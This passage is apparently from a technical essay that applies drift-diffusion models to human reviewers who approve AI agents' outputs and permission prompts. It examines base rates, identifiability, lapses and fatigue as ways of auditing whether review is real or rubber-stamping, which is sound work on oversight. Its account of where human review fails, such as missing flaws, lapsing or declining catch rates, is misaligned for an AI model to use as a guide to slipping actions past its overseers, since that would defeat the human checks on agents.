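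These results give Xu and colleagues' idea some indirect support, because a reviewer who has learned that most AI outputs are good has met a high base rate, and high base rates move the starting point. But other experiments find a less clear division. *Oscillatory signatures of monitoring and anticipatory strategies for probabilistic vs deterministic cues* reports that 54 people shifted their starting point further as a cue became more informative about whether a target would appear. *Computational and neural signatures of pre and post-sensory expectation bias* found that changes in both the starting point and the drift rate best explained the effect of expectation cues. In *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making*, a change in drift rate explained the effect of such cues better than a change in starting point did, and a model with both explained it best.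 One possible reason for the disagreement is that only some researchers use models in which the bias varies randomly from trial to trial.

Habituation might also work through the drift rate. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* (Urai, de Gee and colleagues, 2019) analysed six data sets in which people judged moving dots, visual patterns or sounds. Many participants tended to repeat their previous answer, and others tended to switch. The paper found that the drift rate explained how strongly each person repeated or switched, while the starting point, until then the usual explanation, did not. The bias was present in slow decisions as well as fast ones, as a drift bias predicts, and it faded over about three trials.

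If reviewers are like the participants who repeated themselves, a run of approvals would make the next output look better to them, apart from any expectation about how often outputs are good. But an effect that fades within three trials is very different from a habit that forms over months, so we cannot tell from these data which parameter changes when a reviewer becomes complacent.

People may also favor the answer they hope is true. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* describes a task in which participants judged from incoming evidence whether they were visiting a desirable or an undesirable factory. The best model included a bias toward the desirable answer in both the starting point and the drift rate. The starting point shifted only slightly, to 0.512, where 0.5 is neutral. A reviewer with a deadline has a similar reason to hope that an output is fine.

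Penalties, which an employer controls, are another influence. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* (2019), Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues asked 16 people to press a key when a square appeared in a rapid stream of line patterns. In some blocks they told participants to catch every square and fined them for misses, and in others they told them to respond only when certain and fined them for false alarms. When fined for misses, participants missed a median of 186 squares, compared with 419 when fined for false alarms, but their false alarms rose from 12 to 65. For 15 of the 16 people, a model in which the drift rate changed fitted better than one in which the starting point changed, although Kloosterman and colleagues note that the two fits looked about equally good by eye.

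If a square stands for a flaw, fines for missed flaws should shift the drift away from approval. When the participants were fined for misses, they became more willing to report squares but no better at spotting them, and their estimated drift rate for telling squares from non-squares was somewhat lower. An employer who punishes missed flaws might likewise get more rejections of both good and flawed outputs, without reviewers becoming more sensitive to quality.

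Even a reliable estimate of a lean does not reveal its cause. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, had people judge whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line. They biased the answers by making one answer correct more often, punishing one kind of mistake more heavily, or adding arrowheads that create an illusion of length. When participants reproduced the line, only the arrowheads changed the length they drew. The other two methods changed their answers but not how long the line looked to them.

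Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues then fitted the diffusion model to the choices and response times of 220 people in similar experiments. Base rates and penalties mostly affected the starting point, and the illusion mostly affected the drift, but base rates and penalties also changed the drift. The researchers could recognise the illusion by comparing the three conditions, and concluded that estimates from a single condition would not have been enough. An auditor who finds a drift towards approval in one reviewer's record has the equivalent of a single condition, and cannot tell whether flawed outputs look good to the reviewer or whether the reviewer sees the flaws and chooses to approve them anyway.

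### When approving on little evidence is rational

A lean towards approval is not necessarily a mistake. If most outputs are good, a sensible reviewer takes that into account, and probability theory determines by how much. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* sets out the optimal rule for decisions of this kind. The decision-maker adds the evidence to what she believed beforehand, and responds once the sum passes a threshold. Both quantities are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the output is good divided by the probability that it is flawed:

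log-odds now = log-odds before looking + evidence from the output

Suppose that 95% of an AI system's outputs are good. Before a reviewer looks at an output, the log-odds that it is good are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Approving at 95% certainty requires the same log-odds, so an ideal reviewer with that standard would approve every output without looking at it.

A reviewer who wants to be 99% certain before giving either verdict has boundaries at ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 and −4.60. She starts at 2.94, so her relative starting point is

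w = (2.94 + 4.60) / (2 × 4.60) = 0.82

The reviewer has to look at the output, but she starts more than four-fifths of the way to approval. If her drift rates are 1 for good outputs and −1 for flawed ones, she approves 99.96% of good outputs in an average of 0.82 seconds, and still approves 19.2% of flawed ones. Only 1% of the outputs she approves are flawed, which matches her standard.

By the same reasoning, the reviewer's head start is justified when enough of the outputs in her queue are good. With a = 3 and drift rates of 1 and −1, her boundaries correspond to 95.3% certainty, and w = 0.9 is the best starting point if 91.7% of outputs are good. In that queue, 95.3% of her approvals and 95.3% of her rejections would be correct, though she would also approve 54.8% of the flawed outputs. If only half of the outputs were good, the same starting point would be a serious error, because more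 than a third of the outputs she approved would be flawed. Her parameters are the same in both queues, so an auditor can't judge them without knowing how common flaws are.

A drift bias toward approval can be rational too. When every output is equally easy to judge, base rates should affect only the starting point. But some flaws stay uncertain however long a reviewer looks, and Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues point out that a sensible person would then let the base rate influence slow decisions as well, which appears in the model as a drift bias. Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues (2011) propose that the brain gives prior knowledge more weight as time passes, because a slow decision probably means the evidence is unreliable. A reviewer who looks at an obscure change for a long time and then approves it because the agent is usually right may be following that rule.

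Whether 95% or 99% certainty is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues stress that the best threshold depends on the decision-maker's goal. One classic goal is to minimise the Bayes risk, a weighted sum of decision time and error rate. For reviews, missed flaws and needless rejections need separate weights, because deleting a customer database does far more harm than asking an agent to try again.

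Whether outputs are worth reviewing at all can depend on costs. In every hundred outputs, the reviewer with the 99% standard stops about four flawed ones that would get through if she approved everything unseen. If her few wrong rejections cost little, reviewing is worthwhile when a missed flaw costs more than about 25 times as much as one review. If a review takes a minute in total, it is justified for errors that take a day to repair but not for errors that take ten minutes. A lean towards approval becomes a fault when it is stronger than the share of good outputs and the cost of a missed flaw can justify. The organisation has to provide both of these numbers because the model does not supply them.

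A reviewer who cares about the consequences of mistakes should decide differently when those consequences are worse. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger penalties for errors raised people's thresholds, while larger rewards lowered them and increased the drift rate. An auditor could look for the same response by comparing a reviewer's parameters on low-stakes and high-stakes outputs. Someone who starts at w = 0.9 for both a change of button colour and a change to the payment system is probably not weighing the consequences.

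Xu and colleagues apply a stricter standard, counting a frictionless, one-click acceptance as a failure even when the output is correct. They are right that a correct output does not justify the approval, but the ideal reviewer with the 95% standard would also accept with one click. They would add friction only in areas such as medicine, the courts and cybersecurity, and not in low-stakes searches for information or where a delay could be fatal, so their standard also depends on the stakes.

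Organisations can still have good reason to want a more neutral starting point than the one that would be best for an individual reviewer, given the base rate and the consequences of errors. The base rate comes from the AI system's past outputs, so a reviewer who relies on it will be slow to notice if the system gets worse or someone starts to manipulate it. A strongly biased starting point also makes annotators' labels less useful. Developers collect labels to learn what annotators found in each response, and a label that mainly reflects the quality of earlier responses contains little of that information.

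## What the data can and cannot determine

Fitting software produces a value for every parameter, even when the data contain almost no information about some of them. A parameter is identifiable if only one value fits the data. Collecting more reviews solves some identifiability problems, but others remain no matter how many reviews an auditor collects.

### The unit of evidence

The unit of evidence is the simplest example of something the data cannot determine, because it is arbitrary. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, analysts therefore have to fix the value of the drift rate, the boundary separation or the noise, and most fix the noise.

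Setting the noise parameter s to 1 for everyone can distort comparisons between people, because the model then estimates drift rate and boundary separation relative to each person's noise. Suppose that Anna and Ben both have a drift rate of 1 and a boundary separation of 3, but Ben's evidence is twice as noisy (s = 2, compared with 1 for Anna). An analyst who sets s = 1 for both will estimate Ben's drift rate at 0.5 and his boundary separation at 1.5. Ben will look less cautious than Anna, although he demands just as much evidence.

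The same problem arises between easy and hard items. *The Brain Uses Reliability of Stimulus Information when Making Perceptual Decisions* (2015) fitted one set of choices and mean response times with several versions of the diffusion model, each making a different assumption about what changes with stimulus strength. It needed recordings of brain activity to tell which versions were plausible. An auditor will not have such recordings, but the relative starting point w, and whether quality sensitivity is zero, do not depend on the choice of unit.

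### Approval times do not show which way the evidence pointed

A more serious limit concerns approvals. Let g(t) be the density of approvals at decision time t for a reviewer whose drift rate is zero. It depends on a and z. Adding a drift rate v makes every path from z to a that takes time t more or less likely by the same factor, whatever route the path takes in between. With s = 1, the density of approvals becomes

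e^(v(a − z) − v²t/2) · g(t)

The factor e^(v(a − z)) does not contain t, so it affects how many approvals there are but not when they happen. To get the distribution of times among approvals alone, we divide by the total probability of approval, and this factor cancels:

density among approvals = e^(−v²t/2) · g(t) / ∫ e^(−v²u/2) · g(u) du

The distribution of approval times depends on the drift rate v only through v², so a drift rate of −1 gives exactly the same approval times as a drift rate of +1. The careful reviewer from the earlier tables (a = 3, z = 1.5) approves good outputs about 20 times as often as flawed ones, yet her approvals take 1.36 seconds on average in both cases. She approves a flawed output only when noise pushes the evidence hard towards approval, and the evidence then reaches the approval boundary as fast as it does when she approves a good output.

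An auditor can't use approval times to pick out the approvals where the evidence pointed to rejection. Rejection times have the same limitation. The sign of the drift rate shows up only in how often the reviewer gives each verdict. A neutral reviewer with a single drift rate gives e^(va) approvals for every rejection, so the sign can't be recovered from a log that omits rejections. Even a complete log shows only that the drift was towards approval for most outputs. To learn whether this was true of the flawed outputs, the auditor has to know which ones were flawed.

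Variation from one decision to the next changes this result, but in a way that is hard to use. Suppose that drift rates vary normally around v for good outputs and around −v for flawed ones, with standard deviation η, and that the queue contains equally many of each. At decision time t, the ratio of correct to wrong approvals is

e^(2v(a − z) / (1 + η²t))

If the drift rate does not vary between decisions (η = 0), the ratio of correct to wrong approvals is about 20 at every response time. With η = 1, it falls from 7.4 at half a second to 2.7 at two seconds and 1.6 at five seconds, so slow approvals are more likely to be wrong than fast ones. Variation in the starting point has the opposite effect. If the careful reviewer starts half of her decisions at 0.75 and half at 2.25, her wrong approvals take 0.76 seconds on average and her correct ones take 1.21 seconds. An auditor can't interpret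 the speed of an approval without knowing which kind of variation dominates, and can't determine that from the record unless it shows which approvals were wrong.

### When a reviewer approves nearly everything

If a reviewer almost never rejects, the rejection boundary hardly affects the data. The approval times then depend only on the distance to the approval boundary (a − z) and the size of the drift rate (v). The mean approval time is (a − z)/v, and the variance is (a − z)/v³.

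A neutral reviewer and one biased toward approval can produce records that look the same. Suppose two reviewers both have a drift rate of 2 on the outputs in their queue. The first has a = 4 and z = 2, which is neutral, and the second has a = 10 and z = 8, which is four-fifths of the way to approval. Both approve after one second on average, and neither is likely to reject anything in a thousand outputs.

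Confusing the two does little harm, because they would also approve similar shares of flawed outputs. With a drift rate of −1 on flawed outputs, each would approve about 2% of them, and with a drift rate of +1, nearly all. The auditor needs the drift rate on flawed outputs, but a record of good outputs contains no information about it.

The EZ-diffusion method shows how estimates break down in this situation. With R as the share of correct verdicts, V as the variance of the response times and L = ln(R / (1 − R)), its estimate of the drift rate is

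v = [ L·(R²L − RL + R − ½) / V ]^(1/4)

The formula takes a fourth root. A square root would give nearly the same number for the careful reviewer, because the quantity in brackets is close to 1, but not for most reviewers.

When a reviewer's record is perfect (R = 1), the formula for L divides by zero and there is no estimate. Analysts can avoid this by treating the record as if it contained a fraction of an error, but the estimate then depends on the fraction they choose. With 200 verdicts and a variance of 0.5, half an error gives a boundary separation of 3.9, and a tenth of an error gives 4.6. When accuracy is nearly perfect, a few real errors also change the estimate a great deal. One error in 200 gives 3.5, and four errors give 2.9.

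EZ-diffusion's assumption of a neutral start, z = a/2, causes further errors. Suppose the reviewer with a head start from the earlier table (a = 3, w = 0.9) judges only good outputs, with a true drift rate of 1 and a non-decision time of 0.5 seconds. EZ-diffusion would estimate her drift rate at 1.85 and her non-decision time at −0.1 seconds, so her head start would look like unusually clear evidence. An analyst could spot this error because a negative time is impossible, but if she needed a full second to read and click, the estimate would be a plausible 0.4 seconds.

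Other fitting methods carry the same risk when they fix a parameter at the wrong value. *On the relation between the (censored) shifted Wald and the Wiener distribution* (2015) illustrates this with three fictional people whose starting points change between two conditions. With an unsuitable constraint, the fit recovers everyone's parameters in one condition but distorts the comparison between the three people in the other.

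### When nobody has labelled the outputs

Rejections alone do not solve the problem. Suppose Anna and Ben both have a = 3 and a neutral start, and 95% of the outputs they review are good. Anna's drift rate is 1 on good outputs and −1 on flawed ones. Ben responds to formatting, so his drift rate is 1 on neat outputs and −1 on untidy ones. 95% of the outputs are neat, and neatness is unrelated to quality.

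Anna and Ben both approve 90.7% of outputs, and the model predicts the same distribution of times for both. But Anna approves 4.7% of flawed outputs, while Ben approves 90.7% of them. Ben is a rubber stamp by the definition used here, although he looks at every output and rejects nearly one in ten. Even a million unlabelled reviews would not distinguish him from Anna, which is the main reason for planting known errors in a review queue.

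Without labels, an analyst can't estimate quality sensitivity and has to describe the whole queue with a single drift rate. That rate then trades off against the starting point and the boundary separation. A neutral reviewer with a boundary separation of 3 and a drift rate of 1 approves 95.3% of outputs and takes 1.36 seconds on average. A reviewer who gets no evidence (a drift rate of 0) has the same approval rate and average time if she starts 95.3% of the way to approval and has a boundary separation of 5.5. Her approvals are quicker than the first reviewer's, at 0.93 seconds on average, and her rejections take ten seconds on average, but a hundred reviews would include only about five rejections.

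The full distribution of times is therefore much more useful than the average. *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (2019) proves that, when a person chooses repeatedly between the same two options, the choices and the full distribution of times determine both the drift and the shape of the boundaries. A test based only on the average choice and the average time would accept any model that matches those two numbers. But reviewers seldom see the same output twice, so an analyst has to pool different outputs and assume they are alike.

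### How many reviews and how many errors

Even when a parameter is identifiable in principle, a short record may contain too little data to estimate it precisely. Researchers test this with parameter recovery. They choose parameter values, simulate data from them, fit the model to the simulated data and check whether the estimates match the chosen values.

Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues used this method in *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models* (2025) to find out how many errors are needed to estimate the models' parameters reliably. They took realistic parameter values from 17 published experiments and simulated 100 data sets for each combination of error rate and number of decisions. The table gives the correlation between true and estimated values for the diffusion model, where 1 would be perfect.

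| Error rate | a, 150 decisions | v, 150 decisions | v/a, 150 decisions | a, 1,200 decisions | v, 1,200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When a reviewer makes few errors, raising the drift rate (v) and the boundary separation (a) together hardly changes the diffusion model's predictions. The ratio v/a can be estimated well, but the separate estimates of v and a are unreliable and tend to be too high. A reviewer with a short and nearly faultless record would therefore look more cautious and more perceptive than she is. Low error rates also exaggerated differences in drift rate between groups. The same problem was worse in the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), where even the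 ratio of drift rate to threshold was unreliable with 150 decisions.

Lüken and colleagues recommend tasks with error rates of 15% to 35% for records of around 150 decisions, and at least 5% for long records, though 2% may be enough for the diffusion model. They cite earlier simulations in which the diffusion model needed more data when fewer than 4% of responses reached one of the boundaries. Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts, so 3% of responses reach the rejection boundary, which is below that threshold.

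One set of simulations recovered the starting point well even when the simulated participants made no errors. Those participants responded to two kinds of stimuli, so they still gave both answers. A reviewer who approves everything gives only one answer, so her record shows only the distance from the starting point to the approval boundary.

The expert guide by Boag and colleagues recommends about 200 decisions per condition for estimates about an individual, and finds little benefit beyond about 500. At the bare minimum, ten of those decisions should be errors. Fifty to 100 decisions may be enough for a simple model in which only one parameter differs between conditions, while reliable estimates of the variation between decisions can take several thousand. *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* similarly reports that, for the basic diffusion model, 100 decisions give fairly reliable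 drift rates and more than 500 bring no improvement.

Boag and colleagues stress that the rarest kind of decision limits what the data can determine. For an auditor, that is usually a verdict on a flawed output. If one output in a hundred is flawed, a reviewer would have to review 20,000 outputs to give 200 verdicts on flawed ones. Her skill, her habits and the AI system would probably all change in that time, but the standard models assume that the parameters stay stable within a condition.

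When data are scarce, fitting fewer parameters often helps. *Model Complexity in Diffusion Modeling* observes that researchers commonly fit all seven parameters of the full model, sometimes to as few as 100 decisions, although the work that introduced the extra parameters used far larger data sets. Researchers usually simplify the model by dropping the parameters for variation between decisions. Boag and colleagues advise checking whether the simpler and fuller models lead to the same conclusion. Without that variation, however, approval times again contain no information about the drift rate's sign.

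Hierarchical fitting, which estimates a group of reviewers together, is the other standard remedy for short records. Lüken and colleagues fitted each simulated person separately and leave open whether hierarchical fitting would help when errors are rare. It can make good use of a handful of rejections from each of fifty reviewers, but it can't separate Anna from Ben, because adding more unlabelled records doesn't supply the missing labels.

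Adding an experimental condition can improve the diffusion model's estimates. Lüken and colleagues simulated people working under both speed and accuracy instructions, allowing only the boundary separation to change, and the estimates improved even at low error rates. This improvement depends on the assumption that the instructions don't affect the drift rate. Adding easier and harder items did not reduce the bias in the estimates.

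### A blinded test with seventeen teams

Parameter recovery assumes the model is true, because the simulated data come from the model. Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, tested the models on data from people instead. Twenty psychology students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, about 2,800 times each. The experimenters varied how many dots moved together, whether the instructions stressed speed or accuracy, and whether one direction was twice as common as the other.

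They built 14 pairs of conditions from these data. The two conditions in a pair differed in one, two or all three of the factors, except in one pair, where they did not differ. Seventeen teams of experts, each using a different method, analyzed the pairs without being told what had changed. For each pair, the teams had to say whether the ease of the task, caution, bias and non-decision time differed, and in which direction.

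On average, 71% of the answers were correct. Teams using the full diffusion model averaged 73%, those using the simple version 74%, and those using the LBA 66%. These scores are less impressive than they sound because a team could have scored 52% by always answering "no difference", which was correct for 29 of the 56 answers.

When the instructions had changed, teams using the diffusion model tended to report a change in non-decision time as well as in caution, and this error accounted for most of their mistakes. Leaving non-decision time out of the scoring raises their average to 83% and the best team's score to 93%, while always answering "no difference" would then score only 36%. Dutilh and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, so it may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. Teams using the LBA often concluded that the task had become easier when only the instructions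 had changed.

Many teams also missed the bias in three pairs where the biased condition was also the one with accuracy instructions. The students' choices there showed no detectable lean, so there was probably no bias to find. A reviewer's lean might likewise not show up in the record whenever she is careful.

The simplest methods did well, so an auditor with good data may not need elaborate software. The best single score, 84%, came from EZ2, an extension of EZ-diffusion that can estimate a starting point. Two teams fitted no model and judged by summary statistics such as the median response time. They averaged 74%, though Dutilh and colleagues point out that these teams drew on years of experience with the models.

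But the data were much better than a typical review log. Both answers were common, between 5% and 25% of responses were wrong, and the teams knew the correct answer to every item. The teams also only had to judge which of two conditions had the higher value. Deciding whether one reviewer's quality sensitivity is close to zero is harder, and the test provides little evidence of how well the models would do it.

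### Whether hurrying a reviewer changes only her caution

The scores in the blinded test depend on how speed instructions affect people. Dutilh and colleagues first assumed that they affect only caution. Psychologists call this selective influence, meaning that each experimental change affects only the parameter it is meant to affect. If the inferences about non-decision time and ease that were scored as mistakes were in fact correct, the ranking of the methods changes. Assuming that accuracy instructions also lengthen non-decision time raises the simple diffusion model's score to 83% and lowers the LBA's to 56% and EZ2's from 84% to 68%.

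There is good evidence that selective influence sometimes fails. Boag and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Rae and colleagues in which time pressure lowered both the threshold and the rate of accumulation, a result that other researchers have since replicated several times. Dutilh and colleagues report that the manipulation of caution in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* had a large effect on boundary separation but also changed the drift rate and non-decision time. One plausible reason is that people told to be accurate try harder, and so get better evidence as well as more of it.

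A tight deadline could reduce a reviewer's quality sensitivity as well as her boundary separation. Suppose that a growing backlog lowers a neutral reviewer's boundary separation from 3 to 2 and her drift rates from 1 and −1 to 0.7 and −0.7. Her accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. An analyst who assumes that her drift rates have not changed would need a boundary separation of 1.4 to explain that accuracy, and would attribute too much of the decline to haste. The analyst could detect the mistake from her decision times, because a boundary separation of 1.4 predicts decisions of 0.42 seconds when she actually takes 0.86. Boag and colleagues therefore recommend fitting models with and without the assumption that drift rates stay the same, and comparing them.

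Changes with experience need the same care in interpretation. Some earlier studies found that both boundary separation and non-decision time fall as people practise a task, but Dutilh and colleagues suggest that perhaps only response caution, which boundary separation represents, had changed.

### Whether the models could ever be wrong

*Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (Jones and Dzhafarov, 2014) argues that sequential sampling models come close to being able to fit any data, in which case they would explain nothing. The diffusion model and the LBA both let the speed of accumulation vary between decisions, usually according to a normal distribution. The paper proves that if this variation may take any form, the models can reproduce every possible pattern of choices and response times.

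In the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), for example, if an accumulator has to rise by one unit, a two-second decision requires a rate of 0.5 units per second and a four-second decision requires 0.25. An analyst can therefore choose a distribution of rates that exactly matches any decision times a person produces. The model makes testable predictions only because it assumes that the rates follow a bell curve, which most researchers treat as a technical detail. Without that assumption, selective influence would make the model testable only if speed instructions left the rates unchanged, and the experiments on time pressure contradict this.

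*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), a reply in the same journal, accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. It says that a model with infinitely flexible distributions would fit anything, and that this is why nobody had proposed one in over half a century of work. It also rejects the claim that existing models owe their success to their assumptions about distributions. The standard models can fail, as Boag and colleagues note, because they can't fit response times that form a symmetrical bell curve or have their long tail on the fast side.

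Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, then asked how much flexibility remains under more realistic restrictions. He required the distribution of rates to have a single peak and stay the same under speed and accuracy instructions, and he kept substantial noise in the diffusion model. Even so, a model without starting-point variation could closely imitate the standard model, which includes that variation.

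This result matters for auditors because the standard explanation of unusually quick wrong approvals is variation in the starting point, and Jones shows that an unusual spread of drift rates could produce the same times. This is much less of a problem when auditors can compare approval rates for outputs labelled good or flawed. If a reviewer approves 95% of good outputs and 20% of flawed ones, her verdicts depend on quality whatever the shape of the distributions. The shape matters most when an auditor has little except approval times, because the auditor can then infer the direction of the evidence only by making assumptions about how decisions vary.

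## Reviewers who evaluate some outputs and wave others through

The fits described so far assume that a reviewer reaches every verdict in the same way. But a reviewer may study one output and approve the next without looking at it. A reviewer who approves without looking accumulates no evidence, so that approval has no drift rate or boundary separation.

A mixture model allows for both. With probability p the reviewer approves without looking (a lapse), and otherwise the diffusion process runs as usual:

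P(approve) = p + (1 − p) · P(approve when evaluating)

The careful reviewer from the earlier tables approves 95.3% of good outputs and 4.7% of flawed ones. If she lapses on half of all outputs, approving them without evaluation, she approves 97.6% of the good ones and 52.4% of the flawed ones. Her quality sensitivity is still 1, because it describes only the outputs she evaluates, so an auditor also has to know p, the proportion of outputs on which she lapses. At p = 0.9, she would approve 90.5% of flawed outputs with the same sensitivity.

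Verdicts alone aren't enough to detect the lapses. The reviewer with a head start (w = 0.9) evaluates everything, yet she approves 99.8% of good outputs and 54.8% of flawed ones, nearly the same rates as the lapsing reviewer. A neutral reviewer with a = 3 and drift rates of 1.24 on good outputs and 0.03 on flawed ones would match the lapsing reviewer's rates exactly. The verdicts do limit how large p can be. If lapses are equally common on good and flawed outputs, p can't exceed the share of flawed outputs the reviewer approves, which is 52.4% here.

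Response times contain more information. Suppose a lapse takes 0.26 seconds, while encoding and clicking take 0.5 seconds when the reviewer evaluates. The times in this table include both.

| Reviewer | Approves good / flawed outputs | Mean approval time, good / flawed | Mean rejection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses on half | 97.6% / 52.4% | 1.04 s / 0.33 s | 1.86 s |
| Head start | 99.8% / 54.8% | 0.79 s / 0.79 s | 2.49 s |

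The lapsing reviewer's approval times have two peaks, one at about a quarter of a second and one at a little over a second, with almost nothing between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. The other reviewer's approvals have a single peak just after half a second and a long tail. An auditor can see this difference without knowing which outputs were flawed. An auditor who does know can also compare the times of wrong and correct approvals. The lapsing reviewer's wrong approvals are much faster than her correct ones, because about 95% of them are lapses. This is weaker evidence of lapsing, since variation in the starting point also produces fast wrong approvals.

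The peaks merge if lapses take as long as evaluations. For example, a reviewer who opens an output, answers a message and then clicks "approve" can take as long as one who reads the output carefully. The model also assumes that lapses are unrelated to the output. But a reviewer may skip outputs that look routine, and if those outputs are more often good, the reviewer is already evaluating them crudely by choosing which to skip.

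### Fitting one process to two kinds of approval

An analyst who ignores lapses will get misleading parameter estimates. For the reviewer who lapses on half of all outputs, the EZ-diffusion formulas give a drift rate of 1.07 on good outputs and 0.04 on flawed ones, when the true values are 1 and −1. Her quality sensitivity appears to be 0.5 rather than 1, and her approval drift appears to be 0.6 rather than 0. She would look like someone who reads everything but judges quality less well than she really does and applies a generous standard. An employer might send her for training when the problem is that she doesn't read half of the outputs.

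The distortion can also make her look better than she is. If she lapses on 95% of outputs, the same formulas give a drift rate of 2.0 on good outputs and a boundary separation of 3.0. An auditor who had only good outputs would conclude that she was as cautious as before and twice as perceptive.

In both cases, a negative estimate of non-decision time would again be a warning sign for the analyst. In the first case, a second warning sign is that the estimated boundary separation is 3.5 on good outputs and 2.3 on flawed ones, since a reviewer can't set her boundaries based on a quality she hasn't judged yet.

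A dispute over a laboratory experiment shows the same problem in real data. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021), 20 people each made 5,000 judgements about striped patches, at five levels of difficulty and five of time pressure. The diffusion model could not reproduce the results when difficulty changed only the drift rate and time pressure changed only the boundary separation. When every parameter was allowed to vary, difficulty and time pressure each changed all of them, and the fit was still imperfect.

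In a reply, Ratcliff and Kang (2021) reanalysed the data and attributed the result to fast guesses. Responses under 300 milliseconds were correct 51.7% of the time, no better than chance, and some participants' response-time distributions had two peaks. Ratcliff and Kang added a guessing process with a mean time of 0.26 seconds to the model. They estimated that people guessed on 74% of trials under the greatest time pressure, on 20% at the next level and on none at the other three. With guessing included, the model fitted well using one set of drift rates for all levels of time pressure.

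Ratcliff and Kang built that restriction into their model, so their evidence for it is that the model still fit the data well. The model did deviate from the data by the usual statistical test, but they regard deviations of that size as normal with so many trials per person. They also set the guessing rate to zero whenever the estimate was below 10%, because small proportions caused errors elsewhere in the fit. The model might therefore miss a reviewer who approves 5% of outputs without evaluating them.

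Laboratory guesses also differ from a reviewer's lapses because the participants guessed either answer at random, whereas a reviewer's lapses are all approvals. Chance accuracy revealed the participants' guesses. The equivalent sign for a reviewer would be a range of short response times in which she approves good and flawed outputs equally often. Researchers often delete responses that are too fast to be real decisions, but an auditor who did so would discard the approvals of most interest.

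### Switching between states

Attention probably comes in spells, but the simple mixture treats lapses on different outputs as independent. A hidden Markov model represents these spells with two unobserved states, such as evaluating and guessing, and a probability of staying in the current state from one decision to the next. If that probability is 0.9, a spell lasts ten decisions on average. Under this model, a quick approval is more likely to be a lapse if the approvals around it were also quick.

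In *Hidden Markov Models of Evidence Accumulation in Speeded Decision Tasks*, Kucharský, Tran and colleagues (2021) combined such switching with a simplified linear ballistic accumulator in which accumulation always starts at zero. In the evaluating state, which they call controlled, the threshold is higher and the correct answer's accumulator usually rises faster. In the guessing state, the threshold is low and the two accumulators rise at about the same rate.

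They tested parameter recovery on 1,000 simulated records of 200 decisions each. In 55 of them, the software repeatedly swapped the labels of the guessing and controlled states, because the likelihood is the same whichever way the states are labelled. In the rest, the correlation between true and estimated values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 for the main accumulation parameters. Recovery was also satisfactory for the probabilities of staying in each state. A version for reviewers should swap labels less often, since only one of its states would produce rejections.

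Kucharský and colleagues then fitted the model to data from 11 people who made quick judgements while the rewards shifted between favouring speed and favouring accuracy. Participants stayed in their current state on about 90% of decisions, and were right at least 75% of the time in the controlled state. But some of the estimated non-decision times were around ten milliseconds, far too short for anyone to see a stimulus and press a key. A likely cause is that the model used one non-decision time for both states, so the fastest guesses determined it.

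The guessing state in that model still accumulated evidence about the answer, which is an odd way to describe a guess. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (Kucharský and Bürkner, 2025) replaces it with a single accumulator that determines only when the person responds, and a coin flip that determines the answer. In a model of reviewers, this state would always approve instead of flipping a coin. The paper's method, which trains a neural network on simulated data, recovered the parameters from simulated records of 400 decisions. It passed a check for misfit for seven of the same 11 people. For one of the other four, its parameter estimates were badly off, but it sorted the decisions into the two states almost exactly as a slower standard method did. That is encouraging for an auditor who mainly wants to know which approvals were lapses. However, neither team compared the inferred states with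 an independent sign of guessing, so these results show at most that two methods of fitting the model agree.

### Gradual change during a session

Reviewers may also gradually become less careful. Schumacher, Köthe and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Superstatistics for Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Cognitive Models*, let the diffusion model's parameters take a small random step after each decision and estimated their whole path from the data. They simulated people whose parameters stayed constant, fluctuated around a constant value, changed gradually or jumped three times in 400 decisions. The estimates tracked all four patterns but lagged behind the jumps. If a reviewer suddenly stopped looking at outputs, the method would show her parameters changing gradually instead of all at once.

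The estimates also have limited precision. Errors of about 0.25 in the drift rate were common, and estimates for roughly the first 25 decisions depended heavily on the prior. Schumacher and colleagues had 11 students each judge 3,200 strings of letters over four days. Boundary separation fell within sessions for many of the students, while drift rates generally rose. The researchers suggest boredom and practice as the reasons, but the experiment wasn't designed to test either.

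A later experiment tested whether such paths follow real changes. Schumacher, Schnuerch and colleagues (2024), in *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models*, asked 14 people in 800 trials whether a patch contained more blue or more orange pixels. The difficulty moved up or down a level every 8 or 16 trials, and the instructions switched between speed and accuracy every 48 trials. The model was not given this schedule, but its estimates of drift rate and boundary separation followed it closely.

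The kind of change was harder to identify. A path of mostly small steps with occasional large ones best described 9 of the 14 people. But in simulations, the analysis correctly identified a mixture of gradual change and sudden jumps only 54% of the time, and misclassified it as jumps alone 43% of the time. It rarely confused purely gradual change with anything else. Confusing the two kinds of change that include jumps did little harm to the parameter estimates.

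Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands at first, but only about 5% later in long sessions. If they were just as likely to catch a dangerous command whenever they looked, they must have looked at about 70% fewer prompts. Alternatively, they may have looked at every prompt but examined each one less closely. The catch rate is the product of how often testers look and how well they do when they look, so it can't distinguish between these explanations, but response times might.

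### Careless answers in surveys and tests

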